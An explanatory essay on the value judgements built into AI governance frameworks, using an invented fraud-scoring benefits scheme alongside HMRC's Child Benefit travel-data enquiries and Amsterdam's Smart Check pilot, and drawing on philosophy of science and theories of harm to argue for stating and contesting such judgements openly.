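# Value assumptions in AI governance: whose needs count, what counts as harm, and how affected people can challenge the answers

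## Where value judgements enter an AI governance framework

An AI governance framework is a law, standard, set of principles or company policy that sets rules for building and using artificial intelligence. Examples include the European Union's AI Act (a law), ISO/IEC 42001 (a standard), the OECD Recommendation on AI (a set of principles) and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (a company policy). *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) distinguishes binding law from voluntary standards and from the policies that companies write for themselves. It reports that only internal review boards enforce those company policies at the leading AI developers.

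Allan Dafoe's definition of AI governance, which Kembery (2024) quotes in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, includes both the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI and the hope that these lead to good decisions. That hope depends on value assumptions, which are judgements about what is good, bad or more important that a framework relies on, whether or not it states them. Even a plain list of risks contains value assumptions. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that what companies and officials present as objective risk results from human choices about "what to name, measure, and address".

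Three more terms recur. Harm is whatever a framework treats as making someone or something worse off in a way that calls for a response, though philosophers disagree about what it is. Flourishing means living well overall, which is more than being free from harm. An affected community is a group of people whose lives are changed by a system or rule, even if they don't use the system.

### An invented example and two real ones

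An invented city pays weekly income support to 40,000 people. A computer model scores each claimant from 0 to 100 for likely fraud. When a score passes a cut-off, the city suspends the payments until the claimant proves entitlement. Two officials, Bell and Osman, each draft a rule for the scheme. Bell used to run the city's budget, and Osman a debt-advice service. Both are competent and want a benefits system that is solvent and fair.

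Two real schemes are similar. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, and in 2025 it used airline passenger data to look for claimants who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, examined the scheme in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Between August and October 2025 HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, suspended each claimant's payments at once and asked for proof of residence. The scheme involved the same design choices that Bell and Osman face, although staff made the decisions by hand after a data match, without AI scoring.

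*Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, describes Smart Check, a model the city piloted on welfare applications from April to July 2023. Smart Check used 15 data points to label an application as worth investigating or not. The label did not suspend anything. One employee checked whether it was sound, a second investigated, and a third decided. According to a press investigation carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, city officials found in the pilot that the system was still not fair and effective. It is no longer in use.

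### The six points of entry

The stated purpose comes first because it determines what counts as success. Bell writes "to reduce losses from fraud". Osman writes "to pay every entitled person the right amount on time", so both fraudulent payments and wrongful suspensions count as mistakes. HMRC's general aim for Child Benefit includes both reducing fraud and paying people correctly, but the National Audit Office found that the travel-data scheme concentrated on detecting fraud and gave too little thought to claimants. Amsterdam included concern for claimants in the purpose itself. Its register entry lists sparing honest applicants an unpleasant investigation, along with preventing debts and keeping welfare affordable.

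Choosing whom the framework protects is also a value judgement. Bell's draft protects taxpayers and the other claimants who share a fixed budget. Osman adds the children and landlords of people whose payments stop. Deciding which people, facts and effects an assessment takes into account is a boundary judgement, and many risk frameworks draw the boundary narrowly. *AI Harmonics* (2025) describes AI risk assessment as mostly built around the firms that provide and adopt systems, with little attention to the people who live with bad outcomes.

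An average that sounds tolerable can also hide a higher error rate for one group. HMRC expected its scheme to affect eligible people amounting to less than 1% of Child Benefit recipients. Residents of Northern Ireland often fly out from home but return through Ireland across the land border, so the flight data showed only their departure. John-Paul Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, reported to Parliament's Treasury Committee that 744 of the 826 Northern Ireland claimants under enquiry were eligible. That is 90%, compared with about 61% of closed cases overall.

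Bell and Osman also disagree about which harms to count. Bell lists the money lost to fraud and the paperwork that falls on honest claimants. Osman lists missed rent, high-interest borrowing and people who never dare to claim again. In its assessment before the rollout, HMRC took a view close to Bell's and predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible people. Claimants later told reporters about sudden loss of income, demands for repayment and the distress of handing over bank statements and medical records. The paperwork was not small either, since people who had travelled to most European countries received a 14-page letter with over 70 questions.

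A severity threshold sets how serious or how likely a harm must be before the framework calls for action. In the invented city, setting this threshold is partly arithmetic. Suppose 800 of the 40,000 claims are fraudulent and the model performs as follows.

| Cut-off | Claimants suspended | Fraudulent | Honest | Fraudulent claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 600 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 400 |

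Moving the cut-off from 90 to 80 stops 200 more fraudulent claims, but 500 more honest people temporarily lose their income. Bell chooses 80 and Osman chooses 90. More data would make the figures in the table more accurate, but they would still have to decide how many honest people it is acceptable to suspend to stop one fraudulent claim.

*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about the EU's AI Act. A regulator of workplace chemicals can use evidence about the dose at which people fall ill. Research on discrimination can trace its causes but cannot determine how much of it is acceptable. The error people most want to avoid also depends on the setting. Doctors usually try hardest not to miss a disease, while criminal courts try hardest not to convict the innocent. Much of the disagreement between Bell and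 Osman arises because Bell thinks of the fraud score as a screening test and Osman thinks of it as a penalty imposed before a hearing.

HMRC faced the same choice. In its 2024 pilot, it judged 61% of the claimants under enquiry to be ineligible, and it took this fairly high rate as support for suspending payments immediately. It could as easily have taken the remaining 39% as a reason not to. The National Audit Office reports that before the wider rollout nobody properly considered how much risk HMRC was willing to accept.

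Another threshold sets how bad things must get for a claimant before the city treats the case as serious. The scales used to set such thresholds favour harms that are easy to count. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI incidents against a set of criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. On a five-level severity scale, neither a wave of non-consensual deepfakes nor psychological harm from chatbots reached level 4 in any single category, although regulators clearly treated both as severe. Each scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine those scores. A claimant with some debt, some distress and a missed hospital appointment could fall below the city's threshold for the same reason.

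The measure of success expresses a purpose in numbers. Bell would report pounds saved, while Osman would report the share of suspended people who turn out to be honest and the number of days until their money returns. HMRC tracked losses prevented and cases confirmed, but it had no direct measure of claimants' experience and could not tell the auditors how long it took on average to restore a payment. It estimated that it prevented £14 of fraud and error for each pound spent on counter-fraud work. That estimate left out the hours claimants spent on the 70 questions. Wrongful suspensions also had little effect on the savings figure, because HMRC backdated the payments it restored.

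Even the number of people wrongly suspended depends on who is counting. Marks's letter reports about 14,400 claimants confirmed as eligible by late July 2026, while the National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* reports over 8,000 eligible claimants suspended without warning. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) found that existing measures across AI ethics concentrate on a narrow set of principles and a few well-known hazards. Orwat and colleagues warn that people may ignore risks that nobody has quantified.

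The last question is who may make or revise these decisions. Bell wants the head of the benefits department to be able to move the cut-off within a day, because fraudsters adapt. Osman wants the elected council to vote on it, on the advice of a panel that includes claimants.

HMRC made the decisive change at a workshop in May 2025. During the pilot, experienced staff had checked payroll records and dropped people who evidently still had a job in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches. The rollout had to rely on temporary staff, who could not do this check, so operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to move it to the end of the process. They treated this as a staffing matter. When HMRC brought back a simpler version of the check that autumn, it automatically restored 5,327 payments.

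Choices drift downwards like this in AI law too. Orwat and colleagues object that the AI Act leaves standards bodies and companies to strike balances between fundamental rights that courts or legislatures would normally strike. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) proposes a simple check: compare the publics that a document names with the people who drafted it or gave evidence. Good intentions do not close the gap between the two. People who do not receive benefits overestimate how far recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when researchers reward them for guessing accurately, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*

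### Stating, justifying and contesting

Suppose the invented city adopts Bell's cut-off and publishes the number. The value assumption behind it would still be unstated. To state it, the city would have to write something like "we accept that 600 honest people will lose their payments for a time so that we can stop 400 fraudulent claims."

Justifying the assumption requires reasons, for instance that the budget is fixed and every pound lost to fraud comes out of another claimant's support. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. The city could explain to a claimant exactly which data raised a score to 84 without giving any reason why 84 is enough to stop someone's income.

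Contestability is the ability of affected people to learn of a judgement, dispute it and have it changed. A city can state and justify its cut-off at length without offering any of this. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) asks for a duty to respond to substantial points, reviewers whose access to the record nobody can revoke, and a visible way for appeals to lead to amended rules. Without these, it argues, the public learns from appeals that "process" is a performance. Official principles can be vague about contestability. Australia's AI Ethics Framework includes it among its eight principles, but *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) found that such guidelines do not explain what it is or how a challenge should work.

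It also matters who can start the process. A law that requires the city to review its cut-off every year creates an agency duty, an obligation on a public body that an affected person cannot personally invoke. A suspended claimant who can demand a fresh decision within ten days has an affected-person right.

Health ethics has an older version of these distinctions. In 1997 Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed conditions under which an insurer could fairly refuse to pay for treatment. As *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* sets them out, the decision-maker must publish its criteria, base them on reasons that fair-minded people could accept, and allow appeals, and these requirements must be enforced. The aim is a legitimate decision, which may not be the right one. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* gives the example of a "not guilty" verdict after a fair trial,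 which a person can accept as legitimate while believing it mistaken. Osman could accept a cut-off of 80 in the same way.

Stating is especially important because the other two depend on it. As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out, nobody can contest a rule that was never recorded, though a record alone creates no right to contest it. A stated standard also gives claimants something to hold the city to. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) favours challenges based on the decision-maker's own principles and the risk of error it has accepted, since most disputes are settled by negotiation, not in court. Suppose the city has declared that it suspends payments only where fraud is more likely than not. Of the 700 people who score between 80 and 90, 500 are honest, so a claimant whose payments are suspended at a score of 84 can point out that the city is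 breaking its own rule, without first having to win an argument about ethics.

HMRC had written down its assumption that the burden would be small, and justified it on the grounds that the alternative was to make every claimant reconfirm eligibility from time to time. Claimants could ask HMRC to reconsider their own cases, but not the rule of suspending payments before claimants could prove eligibility. HMRC revisited that rule after a surge of phone calls, press reports and concern from the Treasury Committee. Since March 2026, claimants have had a month to prove eligibility before their payments stop.

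### What each kind of evidence can answer

We can use philosophical argument to judge whether the city ought to state the trade-off behind its cut-off, but we have to read existing laws, standards and policies to find out what they assume. Their wording seldom shows who shaped it. Membership lists and consultation records give some evidence, but a person can sit on a committee without having much influence.

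Researchers can use interviews, surveys and experiments to find out what claimants and taxpayers care about and how much they disagree, though majority support for 80 would not make 80 right. Another line of research asks whether certain procedures expose assumptions that the drafters had missed. These procedures are sets of questions for drafters and impact assessments, which are documented studies of a system's likely effects, usually made before anyone uses it. Trials in which members of the public write or rank the rules can show whether people can do this work and whether those in charge adopt the result.

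Only real disputes show what happens when people challenge a system already in use, but they over-represent claimants who have time, a lawyer or a contact in the press. Under HMRC's original process, people who did not answer the letter within a month lost the benefit, and those who did not appeal left no dispute to study.

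## The philosophical case for stating value judgements openly

If Bell and Osman hired an analyst to settle their dispute over the cut-off with facts alone, value judgements would still enter the report in at least two places. The analyst might report how many claimants commit fraud, how well the model detects them and how much hardship a suspension causes. Defining "hardship" requires a value judgement. So does deciding how much evidence is enough to report a finding, because that depends on how bad it would be to get the finding wrong.

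Even defenders of neutral science accept that risk analysis requires some value judgements. In *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, MacGillivray (2019) argues that risk assessors should keep values out of weighing evidence, estimating quantities and choosing models. But MacGillivray thinks it would be "ludicrous" to demand the same of risk analysis as a whole, because people cannot decide which risks to tackle, how to frame them or how to rank the consequences without judging what matters. The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether values should influence the technical work between framing a risk and ranking its consequences.

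### Mixed claims

To test a seemingly factual claim like "suspensions cause little hardship" with a survey, the analyst must first decide how to measure hardship. The claim may be true if the analyst counts only hours of paperwork, but false if the measure also includes missed rent and fear of claiming again.

The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls statements like this mixed claims. A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement, whether moral, prudential (about what is good for a person), political or aesthetic. One of her examples is the finding that long commutes go with lower well-being. Some psychologists measure well-being as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, others as satisfaction with life and others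 as good functioning. The choice can change the result. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found in 2010 that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether economic growth makes a country better off depends partly on the measure.

Alexandrova worries about two mistakes in particular, inattention and imposition. Inattention means failing to notice the value judgement. She reports that a British Treasury economist told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Imposition means building into a study a view of well-being that the people studied have good reason to reject. HMRC's prediction of a small burden was also a mixed claim, and people who had lost income had good reason to reject a definition of burden that counted only paperwork.

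She proposes three rules for scientists who make mixed claims. They should uncover the value assumptions in their methods and measures, check whether the finding still holds when people disagree about those values and, if it does not, consult the relevant parties.

Researchers can sometimes unearth a presupposition with a single sentence in the methods section of a paper. It takes more work when they have never settled what they are measuring. Some indices of child well-being combine infant mortality, vaccination and school attendance. No researcher claims that these statistics are the same thing as child well-being, but most don't say what child well-being is. Alexandrova also wants researchers to acknowledge the alternatives and admit that they chose among them partly on values, not just convenience. The city's analyst would have to write something like "we measured hardship as hours spent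 on paperwork, and other people would include debt."

Checking whether different definitions lead to different findings can prevent a lot of argument. If suspensions cause serious hardship by every definition that Bell, Osman and the claimants propose, the city can act on that finding without choosing a definition.

Consultation is for cases where the definition makes a difference. Alexandrova's example is the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS), which between 2010 and 2012 asked the public to comment on a draft measure of national well-being. It asked whether the proposed areas of life gave a complete picture, whether each had the right scope and whether the balance between objective and subjective measures was about right. The final measure included happiness and life satisfaction as well as life expectancy and educational achievement. The ONS dealt with the experts' disagreements partly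 by including as many items as was practical. Bell and Osman cannot do that, because a city must choose between suspending people at 80 and suspending them at 90.

Alexandrova also suggests deliberative polls, in which people hear from experts and discuss the options before they try to agree on one. She would include scholars of well-being, the researchers who collect the data, the officials who will use it and a representative sample of the people it will affect. She admits that such polls are expensive and that nobody knows how useful they would be, but thinks it would be wrong not to try.

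### How much evidence is enough

Even if everyone in the city agreed on what fraud and hardship mean, someone would have to decide how sure to be before acting. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists face this decision whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to judge whether it is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want much more confidence to conclude that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxin than to conclude that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

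We can turn this idea into a formula for the benefits scheme. Let p be the probability that a particular claimant is committing fraud. Let L_false be the badness of suspending an honest claimant, and L_miss the badness of continuing to pay a fraudulent one. Suppose correct decisions do no harm.

If the city suspends the claimant, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected badness is (1 − p) × L_false. If it keeps paying, the expected badness is p × L_miss. Suspending is the better choice when

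(1 − p) × L_false < p × L_miss

Adding p × L_false to both sides gives

L_false < p × (L_false + L_miss)

and dividing by the sum in brackets gives the cut-off:

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

This applies the Bayes criterion, which *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) describes as choosing the action with the greatest expected value. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so the city does not have to assign a monetary value to a family's missed rent, but it does have to compare that loss with a missed fraud.

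To apply the formula, the city must convert the model's scores into probabilities. In the invented figures, 200 of the 300 people who score 90 or more are fraudulent, so p is about 0.67 for that group. Of the 700 people who score between 80 and 90, 200 are fraudulent, so p is about 0.29. Below 80, p is about 0.01.

| L_false : L_miss | Suspend if p exceeds | What the city should do |
|---|---|---|
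| 9:1 | 0.9 | Suspend nobody on the score alone |
| 1:1 | 0.5 | Suspend at 90 and above, as Osman proposes |
| 1:4 | 0.2 | Suspend at 80 and above, as Bell proposes |

Osman's cut-off is compatible with treating a wrongful suspension and a missed fraud as equally bad. Someone who thinks a wrongful suspension is nine times worse should reject both drafts.

The formula also works in reverse, to find the value judgement behind a cut-off that nobody has justified. By lowering the cut-off from 90 to 80, Bell suspends 500 more honest people to stop 200 more frauds. That makes sense only if a missed fraud is at least two and a half times as bad as a wrongful suspension. In HMRC's pilot, 61% of the claimants under enquiry were ineligible, so suspending them was consistent with treating the two errors as equally bad. In Northern Ireland, where about 90% turned out to be eligible, the same policy made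 sense only if paying an ineligible claimant was about nine times as bad as suspending an eligible one. HMRC did not know in advance how many would be eligible, but anyone there would probably have struggled to defend that ratio in public.

The formula treats every wrongful suspension as equally bad, though a claimant with savings loses less than one without. It also assumes that the city can only suspend payments or keep paying, though finding a better option can do more good than arguing about the ratio. For example, HMRC later switched to giving a month's notice, which made a mistaken suspicion far less harmful but meant some extra payments to ineligible people.

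### Whether experts can leave the values to others

Jeffrey thought that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate children needs more confidence in the batch than a vet deciding whether to vaccinate pet monkeys, so a scientist who only declares it safe or unsafe cannot serve both. Similarly, the analyst could tell the city that p is 0.29 and leave the decision to the elected council. The council might then use a lower cut-off for a friendly phone call than for a suspension.

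Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.29 is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.29. Jeffrey denied that scientists need to accept even hypotheses of that kind, but admitted that the difficulties with this view of science might be fatal.

Douglas (2000) gives a more practical reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She argues that scientists take inductive risks when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results, long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, that Dow Chemical toxicologists published in 1978. They fed dioxin to rats for two years and examined slides of the animals' livers for tumours. A pathologist re-read the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1980, and a panel of seven did so in 1990 at the paper industry's request.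 The three readings produced different tumour counts. The panel could not agree on how to classify some of the growths and decided by majority vote.

If a pathologist calls every borderline growth harmless, dioxin will look safer than it may be, and the public may be harmed. Calling them all cancerous may cause industry needless expense. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because the livers from the two higher-dose groups showed visible signs of poisoning. The 1990 reading led the state of Maine to relax its rules.

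The scientists also had to decide whether dioxin has a safe dose. The rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in cancer, but each group had only 50 female rats, too few to detect an increase of one in a hundred. Countries that assumed a safe dose set their limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not. A bigger study would have reduced both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

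As with the borderline slides, someone has to decide how to classify ambiguous cases for the city's model. Suppose some of the old cases used to train it involve an unreported change of address, which could have been fraud or forgetfulness. If the developers label all of these as fraud, the model will give higher scores to people who move often. The council would see only the resulting probability, not the labelling decision that affected it.

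MacGillivray replies that analysts can report results under several models and sets of assumptions, and decision-makers can then add the values explicitly. This keeps scientists from imposing their own moral views, which they have no special authority to do. MacGillivray also complains that writers on Douglas's side tend to treat overregulation as only a cost to industry, although money that a government spends on one risk is not available for another, and Bell could say the same about money lost to fraud.

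The city could follow this advice with its doubtful cases by training the model twice, once with each label, and showing the council both sets of results. But MacGillivray accepts that a full analysis of uncertainty is expensive and rarely complete. Where the analysts cannot test the alternatives, they will have to choose one and should say which error they tried harder to avoid. MacGillivray and Douglas disagree about who should make the value judgements, but under either approach someone has to make them explicit.

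### Legitimacy, knowledge and accountability

Even if someone must make a value judgement, it does not follow that they should tell the public about it. There are three main reasons why they should, and these call for different amounts of openness.

One reason to state value judgements openly is legitimacy towards the people a rule governs. A suspended claimant did not choose the city's ratio and cannot take their claim to another provider. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova argues that the legitimacy of well-being research depends on making value judgements openly, involving the relevant parties and paying attention to conflicts of values, rather than on finding the true theory of well-being. She adds that scientists who take public money should choose measures that fit the public's priorities, or that they can at least justify to the public.

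This reason would apply even if the city had happened to choose the best possible ratio. But claimants would have little reason to accept a published ratio that the city refused to discuss.

Openness may also lead to better knowledge. Rudner thought that scientists who make value decisions unconsciously or haphazardly leave part of their method "scientifically out of control". Holroyd's *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel* gives the example of an economist who uses people's own descriptions of their class and finds that class correlates with lifetime savings. If the economist does not mention this choice, a colleague who thinks of class as occupation may draw a false conclusion from the finding. Stating the choice lets other researchers check whether occupation gives the same result.

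That is plausible for researchers who read one another's methods sections, but less certain for public bodies. HMRC's written prediction of a small burden went uncorrected until people outside HMRC objected. A written assumption can improve knowledge only if people with relevant experience see it and whoever wrote it listens to them.

The other reason is accountability. Douglas points out that when scientists handle doubtful data privately, they take risks on the public's behalf that public decision-makers never get to consider. Voters cannot hold the council responsible for a trade-off that a contractor made while labelling old cases. Accountability requires someone who can check the judgement and has the power to overrule it, and records help with the checking. Because the dioxin slides survived, the EPA and the paper industry could each order a new reading. Residents near a paper mill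 could have asked for one too, but they would have needed seven pathologists and the money to pay them.

Bell might worry that openness would help fraudsters, which is a good reason to keep secret which data raise a claimant's score. It is a much weaker reason to hide the ratio, because knowing that the city considers a missed fraud four times as bad as a wrongful suspension does not help anyone avoid detection.

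### Objections to openness

Some philosophers think analysts can avoid taking sides by putting the value judgement in an "if" clause, as in "if hardship means hours of paperwork, suspensions cause little hardship." The idea goes back to Ernest Nagel, who in 1961 distinguished endorsing an ideal from estimating how far something meets it. Alexandrova replies that someone still has to choose which "if" to study. Researchers cannot simply adopt the community's definition, because community members disagree, and they cannot study every definition, because there are too many. Leaving the choice to philosophers or politicians would waste what scientists have learned about values from their work. Developmental psychologists, for example, consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they know what growing up in an institution does to orphans.

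Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, considers these replies hasty, arguing that researchers could use the majority's definition or report how many people hold each one. In Peters's view, philosophers and politicians who ignored relevant scientific knowledge would be doing their jobs badly. Peters also argues that a clear "if" prevents both inattention and imposition, because the researchers never claim that their definition is the right one. Holroyd recommends "if" clauses for clarity but maintains that choosing one is still a value judgement.

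Peters makes a good case where research papers are concerned, but a city eventually has to decide without the "if". Its analyst can write "if the two errors are equally bad, suspend at 90 and above", but when a claimant scores 84 the city must either stop the payments or continue them. An "if" clause also makes the value judgement visible to everyone, so this objection amounts to a proposal about how to be open. Peters agrees with Alexandrova that scientists and science communicators still often fail to make such judgements explicit.

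A more troubling objection comes from law. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) observes that people often agree on a rule while disagreeing about what ultimately justifies it, which he calls an incompletely theorised agreement. Some people want to protect endangered species because they believe we have duties to nature, others because species keep ecosystems stable or because an obscure plant might provide a medicine. They can all support the same law as long as nobody insists on settling the reason. People can likewise agree that claimants must meet a fixed definition of "disability" to receive social security, without a theory of which disabled people deserve what. Sunstein thinks such agreements help people with different beliefs live together, since nobody has to attack anyone else's deepest commitments. If the city insisted on a complete moral justification for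 its cut-off, it might lose the support of people who would have accepted the number.

A value judgement can be stated openly without a complete justification. The city can state its trade-off without saying whether it is following utilitarianism or a theory of fairness. The judges in Sunstein's account nearly always give reasons, but modest ones. Similarly, the aim of Alexandrova's check for disagreement is a finding that people can accept from several different starting points.

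The objection is stronger when the agreement depends on a vague word. Sunstein notes that legislators have often managed to create regulatory agencies only by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to decide what that meant. If they had been forced to choose a number, they might have passed nothing. Sunstein also quotes Stephen Breyer, who explained that the US Sentencing Commission relied on past practice instead of working out a rational ranking of crimes because there were good arguments "all over the place pointing in opposite directions."

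Demanding precision at that stage could prevent a useful law from passing. The case for openness is stronger later, when an official turns "reasonable" into a cut-off. By then the law exists, and the official's choice determines who loses their income. HMRC's workshop decision about the payroll check was one such choice.

Stating value judgements openly might also encourage people to think that all values are equally good, since everyone has some and nobody can prove theirs. Alexandrova answers with the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's argument that facts can count for or against value judgements, as they can for scientific theories, without logically entailing them. For example, researchers who studied people after divorce came to see divorce as a chance for personal growth as well as a loss. In the city, Osman can produce evidence about missed rent and high-interest loans, and Bell will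 have to explain why a missed fraud is still worse. Osman can do this only because Bell stated the comparison. Alexandrova adds that we can ask people how to measure their well-being without assuming that well-being is whatever they say it is.

Besser, reviewing Alexandrova's *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, notes that some readers will think Alexandrova turns to politics too quickly when philosophical theories disagree. Alexandrova's position does leave a gap, because a fair consultation could still approve a measure that overlooks the suffering of a small group. Members of that group would need to be able to argue that the result was wrong, so the city should not treat a consultation as final.

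Human rights provide a minimum that most governments already accept, but they still leave value judgements to be made, because agreement on rights is often incompletely theorised too. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, describes agreement on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech and equality under the law, as crucial to making constitutions. People who accept the same formulation can disagree sharply about cases, as supporters of racial equality do about affirmative action. A right to social security could rule out leaving an honest claimant with nothing to live on, but the city would still have to decide whether to investigate at a probability of 0.2 or 0.5.

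Some defenders of rights would refuse to weigh the two errors at all, because they believe the city must never take away an honest person's income in order to catch someone else. In the formula, this is like making L_false so large that the cut-off approaches 1, and the city would then not suspend anyone on the basis of a score. This position is respectable, but it is also a value judgement that affects other people. All 800 fraudulent claims would continue until the city found another way to detect them, and the taxpayers and claimants who share the budget could reasonably ask why the city had accepted that cost.

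## What philosophers mean by harm, need and a good life

In the cut-off formula, L_false is how bad it is to suspend an honest claimant. To give it a value, the city needs some idea of what harm is, and philosophers have not agreed on one. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes Ben Bradley, who called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions.

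Two invented claimants illustrate the difficulty. Reid is honest but scores 84, so the city suspends his March payment. A clerk had also mistyped his bank details, so the payment would have failed anyway, and both mistakes take equally long to fix. Shah qualifies for a weekly disability supplement, but the city never tells her about it and she never claims it.

### Three accounts of harm

Most philosophers start from the counterfactual comparative account of harm. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if that person is worse off because of it than in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur. That world is roughly how things would have gone without the event.

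In Reid's case, the bank details are still mistyped in that world. He would have been just as poor without the suspension, so the suspension did not harm him. The clerk's mistake did not harm him either, because the city had already stopped the payment. Reid goes a month without income, yet neither mistake counts as harmful. We could say the two mistakes harmed him jointly, but the city still wouldn't know whether to apologise for its suspension policy.

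Shah's case has the opposite problem. She would have been better off if the city had written to her, so its silence harmed her. Many people would agree, but the same reasoning makes every failure to help a harm. It would mean that a neighbour who knew about the supplement and forgot to mention it also harmed her, and so did a stranger who could have given her £40 and didn't.

LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarises a broader objection from Adam Wingårdh. He argues that in most standard cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the event nor true that he would not have been. If the city had not suspended some other claimant at 84, it might have paid as usual, phoned or opened an investigation, and there may be no fact about which of these it would have done.

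The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm more narrowly, as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. If the city stops paying a fraudster, the fraudster is worse off and so is harmed on the counterfactual account, but not on Feinberg's, because the city has not wronged anyone. Bell would probably welcome that result.

Reid has a good claim that the city wronged him, since it took his income before he could prove his entitlement. Whether his interests suffered a setback depends on what we compare his situation with. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a historical baseline, which compares how a person is doing with how they were doing before. By that standard Reid suffered a setback, because he received his payment in February and not in March. He did not suffer one if we compare his situation with what would have happened anyway. Shah lost nothing by the historical standard,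 because she never had the supplement. We could still say the city thwarted her interest in having it, but only if the city owed her the information.

If harm is the violation of a right, the mistyped bank details are irrelevant. If Reid had a right to be heard before losing his income, the suspension violated it. This account also covers wrongs that leave nobody worse off, such as an official secretly reading Reid's medical records out of curiosity. But a right to the supplement doesn't necessarily include a right to be told about it. If the law only requires the city to pay people who apply, the city hasn't violated Shah's legal rights. A council that counted only violations of legal rights could also reduce the harm in its annual report by granting fewer rights. Appealing to moral rights avoids this problem, but someone then has to justify those rights.

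### A formal definition and its default

Beckers and colleagues wanted a definition that could handle such cases and was precise enough for regulating autonomous systems. They start with a causal model, which lists the relevant variables and gives equations for how they depend on one another. One variable, O, is the outcome for the person, and a utility function u scores each outcome from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The model also includes a default utility d, also between 0 and 1, with which we compare the actual outcome.

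A model of Reid's case needs four variables:

- S is 1 if the city suspends the payment and 0 if it doesn't.
- E is 1 if the bank details are wrong.
- F is 1 if a transfer fails. This requires E = 1 and S = 0, because the city attempts no transfer during a suspension.
- O is "unpaid" if S = 1 or F = 1, and "paid" otherwise.

In the actual case, S = 1, E = 1, F = 0 and O = unpaid. Suppose u(unpaid) = 0.3 and u(paid) = 0.7.

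Next comes causation. Suspending Reid, rather than not suspending him, caused him to be unpaid rather than paid if these conditions hold:

- AC1: The suspension happened and Reid was unpaid.
- AC2: We can hold some (possibly empty) set of other variables at their actual values so that changing S to 0 would result in Reid being paid.
- AC3: The cause contains no unnecessary parts.

If we change S to 0 and hold nothing fixed, the transfer fails (F = 1) and Reid is still unpaid. This is the ordinary "but for" test, and it is why the counterfactual account finds no harm. Under AC2, we can also hold F at 0, since no transfer actually failed. Changing S to 0 then results in payment, so the suspension was a cause. AC3 holds trivially because the cause is a single variable.

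The suspension harmed Reid if two further conditions hold:

- H1: The utility of the actual outcome is below the default, so u(unpaid) < d.
- H2: The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

It strictly harmed him if a third does too:

- H3: The actual outcome is no better than the one the alternative would really have led to.

If the default is being paid, then d = 0.7 and H1 holds. H2 holds because of the causal result above. H3 holds because Reid would have been unpaid either way, so the actual outcome (0.3) is no better than the alternative (0.3). The suspension therefore strictly harmed him, even though it did not change how much money he had.

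For Shah, let u be 0.5 without the supplement and 0.6 with it. The city's silence caused her to go without, so H2 holds. If the default d is 0.6, the silence harmed her. If d is 0.5, H1 fails because her u is not below d, and the city did not harm her. The causal facts are the same in both cases. Bell could set the default at what claimants normally receive, and Osman could set it at everything the law entitles them to. An audit of the city's letters would not show which of them was right.

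The default is therefore a value assumption that someone has to make. Beckers and colleagues compare a diner who doesn't tip a waiter in the United States with one who doesn't tip in a European country where nobody expects it. The causal structure is identical, but only the diner in the United States harms the waiter, because the two waiters can reasonably expect different incomes. The paper gives no general method for choosing a default and treats this flexibility as an advantage, because people who disagree about whether something was harmful can find out exactly what they disagree about.

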